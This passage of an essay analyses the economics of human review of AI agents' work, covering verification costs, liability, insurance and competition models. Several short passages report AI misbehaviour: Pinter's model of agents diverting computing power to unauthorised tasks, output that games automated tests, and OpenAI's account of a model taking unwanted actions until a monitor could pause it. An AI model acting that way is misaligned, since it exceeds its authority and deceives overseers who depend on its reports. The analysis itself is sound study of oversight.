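*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the February 2026 paper by Catalini and colleagues, extends this problem to the whole economy. It ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate and gives each task two costs:

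cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

The time until the outcome is known can be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The model's cost to verify therefore includes the period in which an expert remains answerable for an error that nobody has noticed yet, while the claims office's review cost covers only reading time.

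A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the firm's budget for it. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these conditions they meet.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: agents work and people check them | Runaway risk zone: agents can work, but nobody can afford to check them |
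| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people do the work, and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work, and checking it is too expensive |

Doubling computing power doubles the range of tasks that are cheap to automate, until the range covers everything. The cost to verify doesn't depend on computing power, so progress in AI makes tasks cheaper to automate but not cheaper to verify, and some may even become more expensive to verify. In the model, experts gain experience by doing the work themselves or practising in simulations. If automation halves their hands-on work and no simulated practice replaces it, their experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. Hiring the best experts may not help, because their pay can rise faster than their speed. If someone with four times the experience verifies four times as fast but earns eight times as much,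 verification costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues then ask how much a firm will spend on verification. In simplified form, the firm chooses its verification budget B to minimize

C(B) + ℓ·X(B)

where C is what it spends on verification, X is the harm from unverified output and ℓ is the price the firm pays for each unit of that harm. X is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the share nobody verifies and by how far the agents depart from what people intended. The firm stops when another dollar of verification saves it less than a dollar in liability. If ℓ is zero, verification saves it nothing, so it spends as little as it can. The claims company pays $50 of a $600 loss, so its ℓ is about one-twelfth. It would have to bear about $160, or 27% of the loss, before the two-minute check paid for itself.

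The paper calls the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output passes automated tests and meets targets but fails to do what people wanted. It adds that when one firm verifies its agents, it produces tools and knowledge that help others check theirs. The firm pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, which gives it another reason to verify too little.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

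The model's formulas imply that people can verify no more of agents' work than they can afford to, however capable the agents become. In the model, the share they can verify shrinks if experts lose experience, and it grows or stays the same if liability raises verification budgets.

The paper assumes that human checking stays expensive. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts a check as ordinary execution once a machine can do it, as with a software test. Only checks that machines can't do count as verification, and the model does not show how many of those remain. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which asks when firms will assemble work from outside agents, accepts that verification costs limit such arrangements. It adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, the effect should weaken as those tools improve. Catalini and colleagues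 also allow for better tools, which shorten the time until an outcome is known.

The paper also assumes that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the agent it checks. In the model, AI checking gets cheaper as computing power grows, but it also makes agents drift away from human intentions many times faster. The paper's reason is that systems with the same architecture tend to make the same mistakes, but it does not estimate the size of the effect. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, together they miss 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss the same ones. A firm could measure how much their misses overlap by giving both checkers the same known errors.

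In the model, unverified output adds nothing to production. But an unreviewed agent at the claims office decides 98% of claims correctly, and those decisions are useful. Because the model gives them no value, it rules out the possibility that some work is best left unchecked.

The claim that firms profit from skipping verification needs another condition. The paper's full profit formula includes revenue that rises with the verified share of output, which the simplified version above omits. With that revenue included, a firm with no liability might still verify some of its work, because verified work earns more. Verification budgets collapse only if buyers pay the same for unverified output, perhaps because they can't tell the difference. Catalini and colleagues describe such a market in words but leave the full formal treatment to a later version of the paper.

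Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows that more verification by every firm does not necessarily make people better off. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks their owners did not authorise, which raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Owners can pay for verification that reduces the agents' incentive to divert. But when all firms verify more, wages rise, which makes the agents' useful work less profitable and brings back some of the diversion. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare. The agents in the model pursue a score of their own rather than make ordinary mistakes, so the result does not apply directly to a claims reviewer.

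### How the loss returns to the firm

A court can make a firm compensate a customer for an error by its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

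The customer had a screenshot of the conversation and was willing to pursue a small claim. If one misled customer in ten does the same, a wrong reply of this kind costs the airline about C$65 on average, still above the roughly $17 at which checking a reply paid for itself in the earlier example. If only one in fifty does, the average cost is about C$13, and the airline has no financial reason to check.

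A contract can move the loss without a lawsuit. Catalini and colleagues expect companies that sell agents to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when the agent fails. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* quotes Catalini's name for this, "liability as a service". Suppose the claims company promises to pay its client $150 for every wrong decision. An uncaught error then costs the company $200, and the company gains $0.56 per claim from review.

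The promise is weaker if the client can't trace every error. If the client can prove only half of them, an escaped error costs the company $125 on average, and review loses $0.49 per claim. The client would have to prove about 73% of the errors for review to break even. The company could instead promise $300 for each proven error, but courts may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the loss.

Bauer studies this problem in several legal systems. If a client can prove fault with probability θ, the contract has to pay at least 1/θ times the loss to make up for the errors the client can't prove. English courts strike down agreed damages that are out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. On Bauer's central reading of the cases, a contract can set damages at about three times the loss in Britain but no more than the loss itself in the United States. On these readings, contracts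 can fully compensate clients in only two of the ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting Bauer examines, British software development and British audit. In British legal research and radiology, the law would allow a large enough payment, but the provider could not afford it.

Bauer suggests that firms keep better logs and audit trails when the law limits what they can promise. This raises θ, so clients can prove more errors. A firm that plans to skip review has an incentive to keep worse records, because good ones would make it pay for more of its mistakes.

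Limited liability weakens all these arrangements, since a company can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example, avoiding a rare $1 million error was worth $7 per claim, so review paid for itself even at a 1% error rate. If the company has only $100,000 to lose before it goes bankrupt, avoiding that error is worth only $0.70 per claim to the company. It then loses about seven cents per claim by reviewing, although someone else still bears the other $900,000 of an uncaught error.

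A firm has reason to protect a good reputation, but an error damages it only if customers notice the error and connect it to the firm. Bauer cites Galdin and Silbert's study of an online labour market where language models had made written applications less informative. Everything else that buyers could observe, including platform ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that applications used to convey. Claims companies differ from freelancers, but their clients may also have little to judge by besides work that looks equally polished from everyone.

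### Insurance that covers AI errors, and insurance that excludes them

Liability insurance can weaken a firm's reason to review. Suppose the claims company has promised its client $150 per error and buys a policy that pays 80% of each refund. If the premium is the same whether or not the company reviews, an uncaught error costs it only $80, and it loses $1.12 per claim by reviewing. Insurers rarely cover losses this small and frequent, but the same reasoning applies to larger ones. An insurer can restore the reason to review by charging less when people check the agent's work, or by leaving more of each loss with the firm.

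Many insurers are instead excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Many leading insurers have filed to use the forms. A wrong claims decision would more likely fall under professional liability insurance, where some companies have written their own exclusions. Hamilton Select excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and a Berkley exclusion applies to anyone's use of AI.

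Insurance coverage for AI errors is unsettled. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Firms can also buy policies written for AI. Cowbell plans to offer one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. It covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big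 obstacle*. That article also reports that insurers often run simulations to estimate how often a system fails before they cover it, which is in effect an audit by a company that would pay for the system's errors.

An exclusion gives the firm a stronger reason to review, because the firm bears the loss again. But if it can't pay, the victim is worse off than before the exclusion.

Insurance can also make a reviewer worth paying for even if they catch few errors. National Law Review gives the example of an AI system that writes a false note about a patient. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, the claim is ordinary malpractice and professional liability insurance should pay. If the note triggered a prescription with no person involved, it is unclear whether the policy applies. Suppose the claims company's policy covers its rare $1 million error only when an employee has approved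 the decision. That cover is worth $10 per claim and review costs about $2.10, so the company would keep a reviewer who never caught an error.

### Legal duties and the nominal reviewer

A law can require review even when the firm would lose money on it. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and that firms using them assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has delayed these duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not all are high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not mention ordinary claims decisions, so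 the claims office may fall outside it. The EU's data protection law already requires human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, but only when the person affected asks for it.

One objection to such duties is that a firm can comply by having a reviewer approve the agent's work without really checking it. If the law requires the claims company to review every claim, the cheapest way to comply is to review each one very quickly. A ten-second check costs $0.17 in wages and, by Lijo's formula, catches about 19 out of 200 wrong decisions, compared with 140 for a two-minute check. After subtracting the losses each check prevents, the ten-second check costs the company about nine cents per claim and the two-minute check costs $1.54.

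With everyone's losses included, the ten-second check is still worth about $0.96 per claim, so a weak mandate can be better than none. But if reviewers must understand a case before they can find errors, ten seconds will catch almost nothing and the wages are wasted. Even a two-minute check costs more than it saves overall if it catches fewer than about 18% of errors.

Outsiders have trouble telling a careful reviewer from one who only signs off. Bauer's example is a structural engineer who approves a load calculation produced by AI. The calculation looks excellent whether or not the engineer checked it carefully, so the building's owner can't tell whether the engineer would have caught a mistake. A regulator could require firms to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch, but a firm that chose its own planted errors would have a reason to make them obvious. An independent auditor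 would have to choose the errors and check that reviewers spent as long on ordinary claims as on the test.

Liability avoids this problem because the firm pays for uncaught errors no matter who approved them. But few claimants will sue over $400, and those who never learn that an agent wrongly decided their claim can't sue at all. A duty to review may be the only protection against such errors, provided that somebody tests the reviewers.

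## Whether competing firms keep review voluntarily

When no law requires review, a firm that pays reviewers has to compete with firms that don't. Reviewing every claim costs the claims company $1.54 more per claim than it saves, so a rival without reviewers can charge less. Whether clients move to that rival depends largely on whether they can see how many wrong decisions it makes.

### A model of competing claims companies

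Suppose several companies offer insurers the same service using the same agent. Each company sets a price and chooses r, the share of claims that its employees review. Competition pushes prices down to cost. An insurer picks the company with the lowest total cost, which is the price plus the losses the insurer expects from wrong decisions.

As before, an escaped error costs the company $50 and its client $150. Let v be the net value to the company of reviewing one claim, and g the losses that the review saves the client. Then v is −$1.54, and g is 0.02 × 0.7 × $150, or $2.10. If a client's total cost per claim is T without any review, with review it is

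T − r·(v + g)

The table works this out with an invented $5 per claim for running the agent.

| Per claim | No review | Every claim reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Reviewers' time and false rejections | $0 | $2.10 |
| Company's own losses and repairs | $1.00 | $0.44 |
| **Price** | **$6.00** | **$7.54** |
| Client's losses from errors | $3.00 | $0.90 |
| **Client's total cost** | **$9.00** | **$8.44** |

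If clients can see how reliable each company is, companies keep review. Review raises the price by $1.54 but saves the client $2.10, so the client is $0.56 better off, which equals review's net gain for the company and client combined. A company that dropped its reviewers could cut its price to $6.00 and would still lose its clients. If v + g were negative, clients would prefer the cheaper service and every company would drop review. The claimant's external loss doesn't affect either outcome, because the claimant doesn't choose the company.

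If clients can't tell which companies review their work, they won't pay extra for review, because any company can say it reviews carefully. A company that does review still spends $1.54 more per claim, and at a market price of $6.00 it loses that amount each time. Every company therefore drops review, and clients pay $9.00 in total instead of $8.44. They would pay the extra $1.54 if a company could prove that it reviews its work.

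Competition is only part of the reason firms drop review. A company with no rivals would also save $1.54 per claim by dropping review that its clients can't see. However, it would have profits to pay for review if its managers thought reviewing was right, and price competition removes those profits.

Clients may see part of the difference in quality. Review survives if they value more than about 73% of the errors it prevents. Clients also differ in how much errors cost them. If quality is visible, an insurer that loses more than about $110 per escaped error would choose the reviewed service, and one that loses less would choose the cheaper one, so companies with and without review could both stay in business.

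### A faster rival

Even if clients can see quality, a faster rival can make full review unprofitable. Suppose each claim waits an hour for a reviewer, as it did when the claims office was busiest, and the wait costs the client $1. The client's total cost with full review rises to $9.44, more than the $9.00 it would pay for unreviewed decisions that arrive at once.

A company could respond by reviewing fewer claims. In the earlier example, a program flagged 200 of every 1,000 claims, which contained 16 of the 20 wrong decisions. Reviewing only the flagged claims lowers the client's total cost to about $7.29, not counting the cost of the program. If each flagged claim waits an hour, the total is about $7.49, still below the faster rival's $9.00. When clients can see quality, competition therefore favours selective review over reviewing every claim or none.

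When clients can't see quality, even a small delay is enough to make a company drop selective review too. The company gains only about $30 per 1,000 claims from reviewing the flagged ones, while the delay costs clients $200. Clients notice slow service in the first week but may not discover a wrong payment for months, so a company competing for new contracts has more reason to be fast than accurate.

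### How clients can learn what they are buying

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a similar market, in which sellers use AI companies' models to answer users' questions. Each seller chooses a model, a price and how much effort to put into checking the answers, but users see only the model and the price. More effort lowers the error rate along the same exponential curve that Lijo uses for reviewers.

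If a seller and a user never deal with each other again, the seller makes no effort to check and the price falls to the fee for using the model. Repeat business changes this, because a user who gets a wrong answer leaves and takes future profit with them. The seller keeps checking if

cost of checking ≤ δ × (error rate without checking − error rate with checking) × future profit

where δ (delta) is how much a dollar in the next period is worth now. A seller with no future profit has nothing to lose, so the price has to stay above cost even though sellers compete.

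In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, sellers check more when more of their users suffer badly from errors. They conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get more checking and pay more for it. In their numerical example, however, sellers switch to a more expensive and more accurate AI model once such users make up about a quarter of the market. Demand for accuracy can therefore lead a seller to buy a better agent instead of checking more.

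Users in this model recognise a wrong answer at once, which an insurer often can't do. Even a company that reviews every claim lets through 60 errors in 10,000, so an insurer that left after the first error would end up leaving every company. It could instead audit 500 random claims a year and change companies if it finds six or more wrong decisions. It should find about ten if nobody reviews the claims and about three if somebody does. By chance, it would leave a company that reviews claims about 8% of the time and stay with one that doesn't about 7% of the time. At ten minutes per claim, the audit costs $5,000 a year, or about four cents per claim for an insurer that sends 10,000 claims a month.

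A company that secretly stopped reviewing would save about $185,000 a year but would probably lose the contract. If it values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, a profit of about $0.25 per claim is enough to keep it reviewing. The insurer's total cost, including the audit, is then about $8.73, still less than $9.00. If the contract also has an even chance of ending each year for unrelated reasons, the company needs a profit of more than $2 per claim, and the insurer does better with unreviewed work. Review is therefore easier to sustain in long contracts than in one-off sales.

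An insurer could also reward the checking itself, if it can observe it, as employers can in the model by Huang and colleagues.

### Why review may shrink without disappearing

In the model so far, companies review either everything or nothing, because each additional review is worth the same as the last. This changes if losses are convex, meaning that they grow faster than the number of unreviewed claims. An insurer might forgive a few wrong payments but cancel the contract after many, or the agent might reuse its own mistakes as precedents. Skipping the first few reviews then does little harm, but each further skipped review does more, so the company stops cutting reviews before it reaches zero.

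The earlier formula for errors that spread gives the best share of claims to leave unreviewed as (c − h)/(2·β·h), where c is the review cost per claim and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed claim when all others are reviewed. Suppose β is 1.5 and h is half of c when it includes harm to everyone who matters to the decision. It is then best to review 67% of claims. The table shows what a company does when it counts only its own part of the harm.

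| Share of the harm the company bears | Share of claims it reviews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 50% or less | 0% |

When losses are convex, a company that bears less and less of the harm reduces review gradually at first and then stops it altogether. It keeps some review only as long as it still bears a substantial part of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues reach a similar result with convex verification costs, where each further check costs more than the last. A firm that bears less than the full harm checks less than would be best for everyone, but it stops checking entirely only when its share of the harm is close to zero. This second result depends on the first checks being nearly free. A firm can come close to that by checking the obviously suspicious cases first. If the first check costs $2, a firm that bears part of the harm may check nothing.

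In some models, competing firms don't check too little. In Pinter's model, if the agents pose no risk to the whole economy, welfare would rise if all firms together cut verification slightly, because each owner ignores how verification affects wages.

### Models in which safety only slows a firm down

Models of races to build advanced AI predict less voluntary caution. They usually concern a handful of developers and a disaster that would harm them all, whereas a wrong insurance decision harms a few people. People nevertheless use the same reasoning to argue that competition will lead firms to drop human review.

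The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much teams dislike losing. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

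Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. However, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e·n)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams choose 20%. Knowing more makes matters worse. If both of two teams know each other's capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

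Safety has some value to the winner here, since an unsafe project can fail, but it never helps a team win. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the stronger assumption that developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and also move more slowly than those who ignore them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the time lost to safety testing an "alignment tax", and in its model players race ahead no matter how large the catastrophe would be. It cites the resignations of safety researchers from leading laboratories in 2024 as evidence that developers already trade safety for speed. The resignations show that some employees believed this was happening, but they don't measure how much testing the companies dropped.

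*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) keeps the rules of the 2013 race but has the winner give away part of the prize. If teams think a donation to good causes is 40% as bad as a disaster, promising to give away half the prize lowers the effective e from 1 to about 0.63. Losing then matters less, so teams choose more safety.

### What changes when customers value safety

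Suppose that buyers in the 2013 model could see safety and preferred it, so that each unit of safety added q to a team's score as well as subtracting 1. A team that cut its safety would then gain less in the race, and the balance would become

s = μ/((1 − q)·e·n)

If q is 0.5, two teams choose full safety instead of 50%, and five choose 40% instead of 20%. If q is 1 or more, cutting safety no longer helps a team win, so every team chooses full safety however many rivals it has. Armstrong and colleagues find that more competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but this no longer holds when buyers reward safety strongly enough.

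Information can also affect races and markets differently. In the race, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are, whereas in the claims market, review survives because clients know how reliable each company is. Publishing error rates could therefore make a market safer even where publishing progress makes a race more dangerous.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning depends only on performance, but the model can vary how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ (theta) is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and spending on safety stays the same, a high θ means that better performance sacrifices a lot of safety. Jensen and colleagues think a low or negative θ, which means little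 or no sacrifice, could describe products that sell only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unsafe.

Some conclusions reverse depending on the value of θ. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and developers double both amounts. Safety then rises by about 19% if θ is 0.5 but falls by about 29% if θ is 2, so cheaper computing power improves safety in the first case and reduces it in the second. Helping a weaker competitor catch up does little harm when θ is low, but encourages both developers to skimp on safety when θ is high.

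*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a market in which safety can bring in revenue directly. A developer makes a general AI system, a specialist adapts it for one field, and they share the income. Suppose each unit of safety earns $4, split equally, and adding *s* units costs a firm *s*² dollars. Each firm then adds one unit without any law requiring it, for a total of two.

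A weak law can reduce the safety that firms would provide voluntarily. If the specialist alone must deliver at least 1.8 units, the developer can add none and leave the specialist to reach the minimum. The developer's profit rises from $3 to $3.60, while the specialist's falls from $3 to $0.36. The specialist still does better than it would by leaving the market, so the product ends up with 1.8 units of safety instead of two. This example uses the paper's equations with invented numbers and keeps the equal split fixed. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both firms can avoid the problem. Similarly, if a law required only the claims company to check its agent, the agent's supplier might do less testing.

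Where customers' preferences play no role, restraint by one firm achieves less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) leaves the value of services to customers out of the developers' final payoff. In an illustrative scenario with three developers, the last stage of development takes 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The scenario's danger and racing speed are assumptions, so the figures aren't forecasts.

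A similar problem arises in the claims market when clients can't see quality. If every company had to review, each client's total cost would fall by $0.56 per claim, but a single company that reviewed voluntarily would lose money. When clients can see quality, companies don't need a common rule, because the company that reviews attracts the clients.

Firms can remain cautious even in a race without customers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop at each moment. Under some conditions racing is the only stable outcome, but at intermediate levels of danger both racing and holding back can be stable, so what each firm expects of the other matters.

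### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

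A winner could lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The probability for a player who always chose Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points in the 10% group and about 7 in the 90% group. Participants in the 90% group still chose Unsafe frequently.

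The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before the experiment. Participants chose Unsafe about as often in the 60% group as in the 90% group, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Among those who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

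Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out participants' first choice (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

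The experiment provides little evidence about whether firms will keep review. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a firm that drops review can pass much of the loss to others. Most importantly, the rules made Safe slower and less rewarding in every round, and there were no customers who could prefer a safer product. The results suggest that if one firm drops review, others may follow. But a manager who answers to clients, lawyers and colleagues may respond differently from someone playing a short online game.

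### What firms that use agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of deployed agents, suggests that firms were keeping people closely involved in 2025. It is the source of the 68% and 74% figures quoted earlier. The study surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on the 86 systems already in production or on trial with users, and interviewed 20 teams.

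The 68% figure for agents that run at most ten steps before a person intervenes is based on answers about 60 systems, 47% of which ran fewer than five. The 74% figure for agents that rely on people to evaluate results is based on only 31 answers. It also includes checks made during development, so it doesn't mean that people review the work of 74% of agents in daily use.

Teams gave practical reasons for involving people. They had few ready-made tests for their agents, and errors became more common as tasks grew more complicated. Many also learned about mistakes late. For example, the makers of an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval find out about errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Technical performance, including reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This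 suggests that legal rules weren't the main reason for keeping people involved, although the question wasn't about review.

The survey fits the competition model reasonably well. For 66% of the systems, users could wait minutes or longer for a response, so the delay from review would matter little. For 52%, the users were the firm's own employees, who could notice errors and whose lost time the firm paid for. At least two of the interviewed teams also used selective review. An AI model scored each output, and people checked those with low scores and a random sample of the rest.

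However, Pan and colleagues found participants partly through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents. They set out to study successful deployments, so they probably missed firms that let an agent run alone and shut it down after an expensive mistake. Companies could also decline to take part, so the study probably missed firms that run agents without review and would rather not discuss it. The answers date from April to November 2025, when agents were less capable, and a limit of ten steps may reflect what those agents could do as much as what their owners thought safe. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

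### A firm that tightened its controls after incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company restored controls after failures in its own use of a model. Employees had limited, monitored access to a new model that could work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted, and OpenAI paused its internal use. It then built new tests from those failures and added a monitor that follows the whole task, not only single actions. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the model should continue.

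OpenAI then restored limited access. It replayed a small number of the earlier cases and, by its own account, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. In a later statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had made stronger monitoring more urgent. It also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of cyber capability.

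OpenAI's response is closer to selective review than to a person checking everything, because software decides when the user should look. The use was also internal, so OpenAI saw many of the errors and bore part of their cost. The competition model predicts that a firm will pay for checks under those conditions. A company has less reason to pay for them when its clients can't see the errors in its work.

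### Firms that cut review

Most known cases of firms cutting review come from software. They include the company that told its engineers to double their output, the heaviest users of AI agents in the study of 224 organisations, and the Claude Code customers whose approval prompts Anthropic replaced with a classifier by default.

These cases show that some firms reduce human review when output grows faster than reviewers can read it, but not that competition forced them to. The software company acted on an order from its own management, and other firms may have decided that their tests made the review unnecessary.

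Reports that firms have kept human review are also hard to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that some teams report large amounts of agent-written code still going through a human check. The amount of code doesn't show how carefully anyone reads it or whether the check ever changes a decision. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers may also put in less effort and lose skill over time. If clients can see that a company employs reviewers but can't see how carefully they read, competition rewards the company with the fastest reviewers, and a survey would still record that company as having kept human review.

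Software is overrepresented in the evidence partly because code-sharing sites record who approved each change, which lets researchers measure review without asking the firm. If an insurer's contractor stops reading its agent's decisions, there is no public record of it. Software also has unusually good automatic tests, so dropping human review is often less risky there than for insurance claims. The cuts in review that researchers can see may therefore be among the least harmful.
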